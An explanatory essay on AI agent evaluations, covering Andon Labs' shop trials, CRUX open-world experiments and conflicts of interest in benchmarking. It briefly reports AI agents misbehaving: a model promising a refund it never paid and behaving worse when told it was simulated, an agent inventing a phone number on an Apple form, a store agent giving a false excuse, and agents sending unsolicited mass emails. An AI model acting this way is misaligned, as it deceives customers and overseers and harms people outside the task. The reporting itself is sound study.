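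In one simulated case, a customer wanted $3.50 back for a faulty product. Opus 4.6 promised the refund but never paid it, reasoning that every dollar mattered. The simulation imposed no penalty for the lie, though a real shop might have lost the customer. A more honest model with the same business skill would have ended up with slightly less money.

Petersson said that models from OpenAI and Google almost never behaved this way in roughly ten runs per model, though he acknowledged that they might be better at hiding it. The bad behaviour stopped when Andon Labs told models that it would score them only on ethics, and got worse when it told them they were in a simulation. The founders don't say how much this behaviour contributed to the high scores of recent Claude models, so those scores may not reflect business ability alone.

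### A shop with human employees

Andon Labs opened a real shop in April 2026. Its launch post, reproduced in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*, said of AI models that "running vending machines is too easy for them now". Around the same time, Petersson was saying that models were far behind humans in the simulation. The founders may have stopped learning much from office machines, but by their own estimate of good play, running vending machines was not too easy for AI.

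The shop, Andon Market, sells books, candles, games and snacks in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. An agent called Luna, which runs on a Claude model, chooses the stock, sets prices and manages two employees. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Luna received $100,000 and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Rent for the full term comes to $270,000, so the shop has to earn a lot just to cover it.

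The San Francisco shop run by the AI agent Luna lost about $13,000 in its first weeks, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, citing Bloomberg. Luna calculated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. That looks too low if it means sales, because after rent it would leave only about $92,000 a year for goods and the pay of two full-time employees. Luna also forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders were right, as t3n's *KI-Agentin als Chefin* (2026) reported in September that the shop was still losing money, though the employees were content.

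Luna made some mistakes that are ordinary for a new manager, such as buying too many candles and scheduling too few staff for a busy weekend. Others were stranger. When people found the shop closed one weekend, Luna said it had decided to give the team a rest. In fact, it had lost track of its scheduling software, which showed staff booked for those days, and was keeping its own confused notes. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that in August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, having forgotten the policy it had written.

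The losses are weak evidence about Luna's ability. Many new shops lose money, and no human manager has run a similar shop with the same rent and budget. Luna also took over a location that the founders had chosen. The scheduling failure is more informative because it is clear without a comparison that the shop should have been open.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm that spring, run by an agent called Mona. The founders wanted to test a business with perishable food, in a country whose rules models might know less well. They had considered San Francisco, but expected permits to take four months there and two weeks in Stockholm. Before the café opened, Mona bought a large quantity of tomatoes, which rotted. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described strong business two weeks after the opening, and Fortune reported that the café passed a labour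 inspection. Two weeks is too short to tell whether business was strong because the café was well managed or because people were curious about a new café run by AI.

Andon Labs also has a benchmark in which models run a radio station, according to Sherwood News, and in September the company said it would open its platform to others.

### How much did people do?

Press accounts often make the agents sound more independent than they were. Fortune wrote that the original office machine had "no human input". Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* reported that Luna had complete control of Andon Market and that the founders could sit back and observe. The companies' own reports and more detailed coverage describe a lot of human work.

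| Test | Money | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Varied widely; Claude Sonnet 4 ended with $968 on average, from $500 | Nothing during the runs |
| Project Vend, first phase | Lost money | Restocked the fridge and played the wholesaler |
| Seven office machines | Over $14,000 in sales, no meaningful profit | Approved purchases, restocked, handled refunds and reminded agents to make a profit |
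| Project Vend, second phase | Few weeks with a loss | Approved purchases, delivered goods, revised instructions and sorted out trouble with customers |
| Vending-Bench 2 | A small fraction of the estimated $63,000 | Nothing during the runs |
| Andon Market | About $13,000 lost in the first weeks, still losing money in September | Signed the lease, got permits, approved significant purchases, handled personnel matters and served customers |

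Physical help is easy to justify, since a language model can't stack shelves, and Andon Labs charged the agents for it. Petersson told Fortune that there are no human "decision-makers", which is a narrower claim than no human input. But according to Moneywise, the company's operations team still approves significant purchases at Andon Market, and approving a purchase is a decision. Andon Labs is also the employees' legal employer, and its staff decide personnel questions, so it isn't clear how far the August dismissal was Luna's decision.

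These safeguards are sensible, especially when someone's job is at stake, but they mean the results describe an AI agent and its supervisors together. Andon Labs could make its reports more useful by counting how often staff blocked a purchase or changed a decision, and estimating what each intervention saved.

### What profit measures

Profit is an attractive measure because it combines many skills in one number. The agent has to find goods, judge demand and negotiate, and keep doing so for months. It is also hard to argue that a model runs a shop well if it sells its stock at a loss. But profit also depends on conditions the agent didn't choose.

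The office customers were unusual in ways that both hurt and helped the agents' business. Many worked in AI and enjoyed trying to break the agents, which reduced profits and, Andon Labs admits, may have made the test less realistic. But they were also more willing than most people to buy from an AI shopkeeper, and they bought engraved metal cubes and company merchandise that an ordinary vending machine would not have sold. An agent that loses money on these customers might therefore break even in a hospital lobby, or sell almost nothing there.

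Novelty also affects Andon Market. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, acknowledges that some customers come because they are curious about the AI, and says this won't sustain a three-year lease. Press coverage also brings in curious visitors. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the startup behind it. If he is right, the shop could be worth it to the company even at a loss.

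A model can also make money without doing anything useful. When Andon Labs told its office assistant, Bengt, to make a small sum of money, it signed up to the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit as both a worker and a client, hoping to profit from the difference in prices. It also tried to sell simple digital images for $100 each. Petersson objected that neither idea provided any value to anyone, which would not be clear from a profit figure alone.

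Petersson accepts that one shop and one café can't show which models make a profit in the real world, and he values the record of how the models behave more. The founders plan to try different models in the same shop, which would at least keep the location and rent the same. But the first model would have benefited from the opening publicity, so a later model could earn less without being worse at the job.

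## What can a single long trial in the real world show?

A single long trial can show that an AI agent can do a task with a given budget and amount of help. It can't show how often the agent would succeed or whether another model would do better. Some researchers call such trials open-world evaluations. Andon Labs' shops are one example, and in others agents have published a phone app, written a compiler and tried to produce publishable research. Most of these trials are too expensive to repeat many times, so researchers rely heavily on the record of what the agent did.

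### What counts as an open-world evaluation

Kapoor and colleagues classify evaluations along five dimensions:

1. Openness: the agent deals with real users, services or platforms, not a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment).
2. Duration: the task would take a person days or weeks, and its many steps depend on each other.
3. Number of tasks: there is only one task, or few enough for researchers to study each closely.
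4. Human intervention: people may step in when the agent meets an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability under test.
5. Method of judging: researchers mainly read the agent's logs, which record its actions and reasoning, and don't rely on one average score.

An evaluation doesn't have to meet all five criteria. Anthropic's C compiler experiment took place in a sandbox, but Kapoor and colleagues include it because it was a single long task that people monitored and judged qualitatively. GDPval could be included or excluded, because OpenAI has experts judge the work but a widely cited version uses an AI grader. Because the category is this loose, readers can't tell much from the label about how far to trust a result.

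### An agent publishes an iPhone app

Kapoor and colleagues started CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run open-world evaluations regularly. In the first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Many benchmarks already test programming, so the team was more interested in how the agent handled security certificates, a privacy policy, compliance questionnaires and Apple's review.

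The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, an open-source harness that works with models from different companies. It had broad control of a virtual Mac and its own accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. Setup took about eight hours of human work and $50 of model usage. The team did two dry runs that stopped before submission. In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app 10 days later.

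People intervened five times, four of them for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability. For example, Apple doesn't let software approve certain security prompts, and OpenClaw crashed once. The fifth intervention was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details that the team had already given it. After a team member prompted it, the agent found a stored key and carried on.

The logs also show that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking the team for one. The team had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged this. Apple approved the app despite the made-up number, a sound switch that does nothing and a badly formatted screenshot. Publication was the team's main criterion for success, but it is a weak sign of quality. Apple's reviewers also raised no serious objections, so the trial doesn't show how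 the agent would have handled a rejection.

The experiment cost about $1,000, of which building and submitting the app cost only $25. The rest went on checking whether Apple had made a decision, partly because the team had shortened the interval between checks from 30 minutes to five. Partway through, the agent found a cheaper way to check without being asked, and its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. Anyone who wanted to flood the store with apps could probably avoid most of the monitoring cost, and would pay for the set-up only once. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before they published.

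### Anthropic's C compiler

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions a computer can run. The project took about two weeks and $20,000 of model usage. According to Kapoor and colleagues' survey of open-world evaluations, the compiler passed 99% of a demanding set of tests written for GCC, a standard open-source compiler. It could also compile the Linux kernel, the PostgreSQL database and the game Doom.

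The compiler produced less efficient code than GCC, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. Once the project reached about 100,000 lines of code, bug fixes started to break working features. The first report on its public bug list is titled "Hello world does not compile", which refers to the simplest program that beginners write.

Enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics compared the result with what a competent compiler engineer would produce. Kapoor and colleagues attribute some of this disagreement to uncertainty about what the experiment was supposed to measure. The experiment is strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-specified task, but weak evidence that they can build a compiler people would want to use. Compilers also suit agents unusually well because they have a precise specification and many existing tests that agents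 can use to check their work.

### Research questions without published answers

CRUX's next experiment, in summer 2026, tested AI agents on work that no program can reliably grade. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which gave agents the main research questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS but not yet made public. Those researchers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agents couldn't find the answers online, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

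One question was whether researchers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data is becoming less accurate on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, with $3,000 of model usage, rented processors for experiments and access to the web. The team gave each agent five days, later extended to six.

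The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They complained of poorly justified data and experiments, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and writing that was hard to understand. In the detector paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could work.

The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed problems with the rented processors and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the trial, nine of 11 collaborators had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, but this didn't happen. The researchers who wrote the original papers also found that the agents' initial ideas resembled their own.

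The agents then gave up on these ideas too quickly, after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

To check whether OpenClaw had caused the failures, the team reran the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent found a real-world dataset, but it repeated many of the same failures and spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. A reader commenting on the team's essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, objected that the experiment measures the model and its harness together, and that budgeting time or deciding when to stop may depend mostly on the harness. The Codex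 run makes it less likely that the failures were specific to OpenClaw, but a better harness might still help.

Kirgis and colleagues consider the results early evidence that frontier models "cannot solve weeks-long, open-ended AI research questions". The evidence covers two questions and five runs, including two pilots with the model's reasoning switched off. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. The agents also had to produce a paper and couldn't report failure instead.

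Princeton University said that CRUX planned a new experiment every one to two months. Kapoor and colleagues listed AI governance, complex software and physical tasks as subjects for later experiments. Kirgis and colleagues intend to repeat the research test with more papers and newer models.

### What one result says about the success rate

Suppose an agent has the same chance of completing a task on every attempt. If that chance were below 5%, the agent would succeed on a single attempt less than one time in 20. One success is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 5%. After n successes in n attempts, the lowest compatible rate is 0.05^(1/n), and after n failures in n attempts, the highest is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

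| Result | Compatible success rates (one-sided 95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 attempt | 5% or more |
| 3 successes in 3 | 37% or more |
| 10 successes in 10 | 74% or more |
| 29 successes in 29 | 90% or more |
| 1 failure in 1 attempt | 95% or less |
| 2 failures in 2 | 78% or less |
| 10 failures in 10 | 26% or less |

Showing that an agent is 90% reliable at one task would take 29 attempts without a failure. Those attempts would cost about $29,000 at the iPhone experiment's price and about $580,000 at the compiler's. Even then, the result would apply only to that task and set-up.

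Even a low success rate may matter. If an agent got an app published only 5% of the time, a spammer paying $25 per attempt would spend about $500 on average for each published app, not counting set-up and monitoring. Apple therefore has good reason to care about a single success, but a company that wants to hand its app releases to an agent learns very little from it.

One success also means less if there were unreported failures. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Kirgis and colleagues raise this problem with AI-written papers that developers submit to ordinary peer review, since they can submit many and announce only the acceptances. The company Sakana reported that one of its three AI-written papers had passed the threshold for a conference workshop, which is much more informative than reporting one acceptance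 without the number of submissions. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting the success rate per dollar, or the chance of at least one success in many attempts, alongside the best result.

Single trials are even worse for ranking models. Suppose one model would succeed 80% of the time and another 40%, and each gets one attempt. The better model alone will succeed in just 48% of such comparisons. The two will get the same result in 44%, and the weaker model alone will succeed in 8%. Kapoor and colleagues accept that open-world evaluations can't cleanly rank models.

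Other researchers deal with this by running more trials or making weaker claims. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested seven models on 36 long AI research and development tasks. Each model attempted each task three times because results vary between runs, for a total of 756 runs. *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026) ran 18 of its 21 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) only once per task, so it names a top group but doesn't rank the models within it.

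A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because a capable agent can fail for many reasons, including a bad harness, a small budget or bad luck. The two rejected papers are stronger evidence than the table implies. They scored 1 and 2 out of 6, far from acceptance, and an agent that usually produced publishable work would be unlikely to score that low twice. According to the logs, both agents had most of their budget left, so a larger budget would probably not have changed the result.

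Kapoor and colleagues say these trials aim to find the "upper bound" of what agents can do, meaning the best result under favourable conditions. For safety decisions, however, a success gives only a lower bound on an agent's abilities, so open-world evaluations don't replace the hard tests that companies used to rule out dangerous abilities.

### Objections and recommendations

Because each trial often has a sample of one, Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to dismiss these evaluations as unscientific. They make six recommendations for future trials:

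1. State which ability the trial measures and what a success would show.
2. Let people help with incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how they did.
3. Analyse the agent's logs and publish them.
4. Monitor the agent automatically during the run.
5. Do dry runs first.
6. Report the cost along with the result.

Replication is the hardest problem. Nobody can repeat the iPhone experiment exactly, since Apple's reviewers and the websites the agent used will have changed. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, because they think standardisation is part of what makes benchmarks unrealistic. They deal with it by publishing the logs so that outsiders can check the analysis. *Transect* (2026), a paper on observing long agent runs, has since used data from the shadow evaluations as its case study. Outsiders can use the logs to find where a run was misread, but they would need more runs to tell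 whether it was typical. Logs can also be hundreds of millions of tokens long, so even careful readers will miss things.

Readers of the same logs can also disagree about why an agent failed. The CRUX team spent over a hundred hours on the research agents' logs and still couldn't agree whether the agents lacked creativity, showed poor judgement or couldn't let go of early conclusions. These explanations suggest different remedies, so the logs are more useful for finding where a run went wrong than for predicting whether a newer model will do better.

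Human help weakens the evidence from a success because it is harder to tell what the agent achieved on its own. In the iPhone experiment, the team attributed the OpenClaw crash to infrastructure, which it admits was a judgement call. If it had blamed the agent, it would have counted two avoidable interventions instead of one. Help can also make a failure stronger evidence. The research agents received a bug fix, an extra day and a request to make their papers more readable, and both papers were still far below the standard.

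Experimenters also usually report on their own work. Carlini works for the company that sells the model he tested. CRUX has the opposite problem, since some of its core members are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon lead to runaway superintelligence, and a failed research agent fits that view. The reviewers weren't independent either. They were co-authors of the evaluation, knew that AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question.

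Kirgis and colleagues disclose their position and recruited collaborators with different expectations. Before the experiments, they surveyed 12 of these collaborators, whose median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept. They published the reviews, but for now they are withholding the detailed logs of one experiment because the human paper isn't public yet. They would like to add people who disagree with them to the core team. Until they do, the low scores are more reassuring than the safeguards, because a modest bias wouldn't turn a good paper into a 1 out of 6.

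Automatic monitoring is mainly useful for protecting other people. The team didn't notice the invented phone number until they read the logs. In AI Village, a long-running project where agents pursue open-ended goals, the agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. A monitor might have caught either problem in time for someone to stop it.

Results from different years are also hard to compare, because an agent that repeats a task next year may find a solution online that didn't exist before. Sandboxes prevent this but make the task less realistic. Shadow evaluations avoid the problem by using unpublished questions, but each question works only until its answer is published. The paper on personality traits is already public, so a fair test of the next model needs either a new question or a way to keep the agent from finding the paper.

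## Who gains when a test is replaced by a harder one?

Most of the people who build, take or sell AI tests gain more than information from a harder one. Evaluators get attention and sometimes funding. Developers get a new scale on which to show progress, and they choose which scores to announce. Some companies sell developers training material for the same kinds of tasks they use in their own tests. These interests don't prove that anyone replaces tests for bad reasons, because evaluators learn very little from a saturated test. But they influence which tests people build and which results the public sees.

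### Evaluators and the advice to launch hard

Adamczewski said on Epoch AI's podcast that there would be a huge "premium" on being the only team with an unsaturated benchmark. But a team could earn the same premium with a test that models fail for uninteresting reasons.

Evaluators often hear that they should aim for very low scores at launch. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, recommend that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark. They draw on Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, and credit him with a "-200%" mindset, which means choosing tasks so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero. Press also wants the tasks to be useful, so that a system that solved them would make people more productive.

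Wei recalls in *Successful language model evals* that researchers stopped using GLUE and SuperGLUE, two sets of language tests, because models saturated them so quickly that it was "hard to show big gains". Konwinski (2024) argued in *ai benchmarks should be like unit tests* that the best models should do miserably on a new benchmark by design, since this directs research towards important weaknesses. His example was SWE-bench, where the leading system then scored 12.5%. These are sensible reasons to advise using harder tests, but they concern future progress and don't make a test better at describing what today's models can do.

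The advice can also distort the test. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 considers an evaluator who tries a frontier model on a set of tasks and keeps only the 30% it fails, so the model scores 0% when the benchmark launches. If those failures had been pure chance, a new model of the same ability would score 70%. Real failures are not pure chance, as shash42 acknowledges, but even some randomness will make scores rise faster than ability.

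shash42 would rather have evaluators optimise against their own benchmark before release, to find out what it really takes to score well. This can reveal shortcuts. On MMMU Pro, a test of questions about images, a system can answer at least half the questions correctly without seeing the images. Such checks take work, and the evaluator who skips them still gets the attention on launch day.

### Developers choose what to announce

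AI developers want tests that leave room for higher scores because they need to show that a new model is better than the last one. Harder tests also take longer to run. According to The Information, OpenAI's Noam Brown said in July 2026 that evaluating a model could eventually take longer than training it, which could slow down development.

Developers have a larger advantage when they can choose among their own results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can enter a prompt and vote on two anonymous models' answers. The Arena became popular partly because multiple-choice exams didn't reflect how people use chatbots. Its users ask new questions every day, so models can't solve it permanently.

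"The Leaderboard Illusion" covered 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

Picking the best score exaggerates ability even if nobody cheats. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Later votes would gradually correct this error, but the company would still have learned which style of answer voters prefer.

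The same companies also received more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI together got about 40% of all the data from the Arena, while 83 open-weight models shared about 30%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. That is good evidence that Arena data helps with Arena-style questions, but not that the model improved at anything else.

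The team discloses that several of its members work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and that they started the study after noticing that users saw one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals. Their interest is a reason for caution about the data shares, which they estimated from the number of votes. Other findings are simple counts. For example, the organisers had removed 205 models without telling the providers, while the official list of removals had 47. The results describe the Arena in April 2025, and its rules may have changed since.

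Selective reporting in developers' own model reports is harder to study. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports, so developers have plenty to choose from. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work and concludes that inconsistent reporting makes results hard to reproduce and developers hard to hold to account. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a database of results from 35 developers that lists how many benchmarks each has reported. With such a database, outsiders can see that a score is missing, but not whether the developer skipped the test or ran it and disliked the result.

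Developers also influence which tests others use, as OpenAI did when it recommended SWE-bench Pro and later withdrew the recommendation. The withdrawal is to OpenAI's credit, but the company was still judging tests used to rank its own models.

### Companies that sell both tests and training data

AfterQuery, like Mercor and Harbor, serves both evaluation and training. It is a data company that reports annualised revenue of over $100 million and a valuation of $300 million, and it also builds benchmarks. One of its benchmarks, IDE-Bench, has 80 tasks in eight codebases. The company wrote seven of the codebases from scratch and never published them, so models can't have seen that code in training.

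Developers can still buy training environments that closely resemble a hidden benchmark. Burnham of Epoch AI thinks this can happen by accident, because it is hard to come up with an original test. An evaluator who then saw scores jump couldn't tell whether models had become better in general.

Companies that sell both evaluations and training data have a commercial reason to publicise what models can't do, since a developer who wants to fix a weakness may buy their data. A benchmark also advertises a company's expertise. None of the cases above includes evidence that a company sold its own test questions, but outsiders would still need to know what a company had sold, and to whom, before they could interpret a rising score on its test.

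Vendors may also criticise rival kinds of test. Surge AI's *Human Evals vs. Academic Benchmarks* says academic benchmarks are error-prone and easy to game, and calls human evaluation the gold standard of frontier labs. It claims that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam are probably wrong. The criticism may well be fair, given how many faulty tasks OpenAI found in SWE-bench, but Surge AI sells human evaluation and has little reason to discuss the faults of human judges.

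People also move between the two businesses. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, writes in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that one of the institute's co-founders and three other employees left to start Mechanize, which makes data for training AI to automate work.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is one of the best-documented cases of a developer paying for a hard test. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had funded it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the funding became public only when OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model.

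Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the solutions. Epoch AI was still finalising a set of 50 problems whose solutions it would keep to itself. It could test any company's models, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. It had also needed permission to name OpenAI as its sponsor, and although it asked before the launch, it received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch AI had been allowed to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many didn't know.

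Epoch AI and OpenAI both gained from the arrangement. Epoch AI had approached several possible funders, and OpenAI gave it the money and technical help for a benchmark that became Epoch AI's best-known work. OpenAI got a test that left models plenty of room to improve, and no other AI company had access to the problems. OpenAI's competitors lost out, as did anyone who wanted to compare models fairly. In 2025, Epoch AI admitted that the exclusive access had reduced confidence in OpenAI's results.

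OpenAI also commissioned the harder Tier 4 problems, on which its GPT-6 Astra now scores close to 100%. Access to the problems probably explains little of that score, because access isn't evidence of training on them, and OpenAI's models have since solved open problems that had no known answers to leak. But people were bound to ask whether access helped, since no other competitor could see the test in advance.

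### Who pays the evaluators now

In 2025, Epoch AI promised to own its future benchmarks, to give all AI companies equal access, possibly for a fee, and to name each benchmark's funders when releasing it. It still works for the companies it evaluates. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists two OpenAI projects for 2026 (an audit of FrontierMath's data and a verifier for the Open Problems set) and an evaluation of Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath.

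The institute says it looks for partners who will give it full editorial independence over publishable results. It doesn't disclose the value of its company contracts, so outsiders can't tell how much it depends on them. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, reasoning that any gains would come when its work matters most. This gives it a small financial interest in the industry's success.

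Most of Epoch AI's disclosed money comes from donors. The foundation Coefficient Giving has given it about $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Only $70,000 of this was specifically for FrontierMath, and an individual donor gave $200,000 for a pilot of another benchmark. These figures don't suggest that donors pay Epoch AI mainly for unsaturated tests, though a famous benchmark probably helps it raise general support.

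METR has stricter funding rules. It has taken no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. The companies do give it access to their models and what it calls significant free tokens. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder explains that refusing payment is expensive because METR has to compete with AI companies for the same staff.

The opposite policy also has a reasonable defence. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair compensation, as in established industries, and that it generally asks its clients for market rates. Its payment never depends on the result. It also refuses other grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and excludes staff with a financial interest in them.

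METR's rule is the better protection, because a paid evaluator may want another contract even if the current one doesn't depend on the result. But neither policy stops developers from refusing access to an evaluator they dislike. For METR's first *Frontier Risk Report*, four companies let it test internal models and could approve which non-public evidence it disclosed, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. An evaluator that wants to test a company's next unreleased model has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, even if the company doesn't fund it.

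### Do harder tests need scarcer experts?

If harder tests need better experts, those experts gain too. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that once models have solved the easy tasks, only the hardest tasks can still tell the best models apart, and very few people can write them. Their model treats a benchmark score as

s = q + ξ + ε / B

Here q is the model's true quality, ξ is a systematic bias such as contamination, ε is random error, and B is the benchmark's validity. When validity falls, random error has a larger effect on the score. Each task adds to validity in proportion to φ(θ − c)(1 − z), where θ is the task's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z is how far the task has leaked or developers have optimised for it. φ is largest when θ equals c, so a task adds most to validity when its difficulty matches the ability of the best models.

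The consequences are easiest to see with numbers. The table assumes a bell-shaped φ, exp(−x²/2), and tasks that haven't leaked.

| Ability of the best models | Contribution of a task of difficulty 0 | Contribution of a task of difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

When the best models have an ability of 0, the harder task is almost useless for comparing them, because they all fail it. An evaluator who follows the "-200%" advice has such a test, which will become informative only later. The failed tasks could still help set an upper bound on ability, but the measurement model covers only how well scores measure quality.

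The formula also fits some tests better than others. It predicts that scores will scatter more and more widely as B approaches zero. METR's time-horizon estimates followed roughly this pattern, but scores on an ordinary saturated exam bunch together.

Esposito and Zhang conclude that the cost of replacing tasks that are no longer useful will rise at an increasing rate. This follows directly from their assumption that the cost of writing a task rises ever more steeply with its difficulty, so their model is not evidence for it. Their evidence is pay data for over 1,000 professionals on micro1, a platform that recruits experts for AI training and evaluation. On average, these experts earned 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium for the hardest quarter of tasks was about 28 percentage points higher than for the easiest quarter, after allowing for field, credentials and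 experience.

This is decent evidence that difficult work pays better. But it covers training and evaluation work in general, so it provides little evidence about the cost of writing benchmark tasks. The reported figures also don't track pay over time, so they can't show that costs rise as models improve. micro1 also benefits if people believe that expert evaluators are scarce and underpaid.

Longer tasks may add more to the cost than higher hourly pay does. Moving from an 8-hour task to a 160-hour task multiplies the working time for a human baseline by 20, while a 28-point premium adds at most about a quarter to the hourly rate.

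Some hard tests, such as MirrorCode and the furniture test, don't need rare experts. Burnham said on Epoch AI's podcast that Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the code for the chess-puzzle benchmark while he checked the output. The scarcity argument fits FrontierMath: Open Problems better. Burnham says the bottleneck there is coming up with suitable problems, and AI systems have not impressed him at finding them. Expert judgement is probably getting scarcer for research mathematics and professional work, but this doesn't hold for all hard tests.

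Esposito and Zhang are more persuasive about incentives. Whoever builds a good public benchmark pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit, so private organisations will build too few of them. Firms also have a reason to influence which tasks a benchmark includes and when its producer retires unfavourable ones. The paper documents no case of such influence, but its proposed remedy would help either way. Under it, benchmark producers would keep current tasks secret but publish who runs the benchmark, how they choose tasks and when they retire them.

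### Self-interest or a worn-out test?

Evaluators surely replace tests in large part because the old ones no longer give them useful information. ezyang (2025), a programmer who built a benchmark from his own work, adds a task only if a leading model has failed it. He doesn't mind when models later solve everything, because that means they have become more useful to him. He tests models for his own purposes, yet selects tasks in much the same way as an organisation that needs publicity, so choosing tasks that models fail isn't by itself a sign of self-interest.

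METR warned readers about the limits of its time-horizon chart roughly six months before it could offer new tasks, which also supports the innocent explanation. An organisation that cared mainly about attention could have kept publishing impressive numbers. The warning may have increased interest in the replacement, but that seems a poor reason for METR to undermine its own chart.

To separate the motives, researchers would need cases where the motives lead to different decisions. An evaluator who wants information should keep a test while it can still rank the models people use, even if it no longer attracts attention. Artificial Analysis's decision to retire Humanity's Last Exam looked a little like following fashion, because the test was still one of the less saturated in Akhtar and colleagues' data, but top scores may have bunched together since those data were collected.

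Evaluators who want information should also publish new tests that models already solve, as Burnham recommends. If researchers could survey abandoned benchmarks and found that models had passed most of them, this would be good evidence that evaluators prefer to publish tests that models fail. For developers, the equivalent evidence would be a complete list of the tests they ran on a model before release, including the results they didn't announce. Singh and colleagues proposed a similar rule for Chatbot Arena that would make every submitted score permanent and public.

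Evaluators could also say in advance when they will retire a test, and report how many candidate tasks they rejected because models could already do them. The number of rejected tasks would probably be the easiest of all this evidence to publish, because filtering tasks this way already requires running the models on them.

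## Why can published results show constant failure while models improve?

Evaluators choose the tasks in a new benchmark largely because the best models fail them, so the failure rate at launch depends on that choice as well as on how able the models are. If evaluators replace every solved test with one that is just as hard for the newest models, they will report about the same failure rate at each launch, however quickly models improve. The failures are real, but because of this selection effect, someone who reads only the launch reports could easily conclude that AI has hardly progressed.

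### A worked example

Suppose a model's chance of completing a task is

success = h / (h + t)

Here h is the model's time horizon and t is the time a skilled person would need, both in hours. This is METR's formula with a slope of 1.

An evaluator launches a test made of 9-hour tasks when the best model has a horizon of one hour. The model completes 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, of them. Models then improve until the best one has a horizon of 36 hours and completes 36 / (36 + 9), or 80%. The evaluator considers the test nearly solved and replaces it with one made of 324-hour tasks, which take a person about eight working weeks. The same model completes 36 / (36 + 324), or 10%, of these. The evaluator therefore reports 90% failure at both launches, although the horizon grew 36-fold between them.

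| Best model's horizon | Score on 9-hour tasks | Score on 324-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% | 0.3% |
| 6 hours | 40% | 2% |
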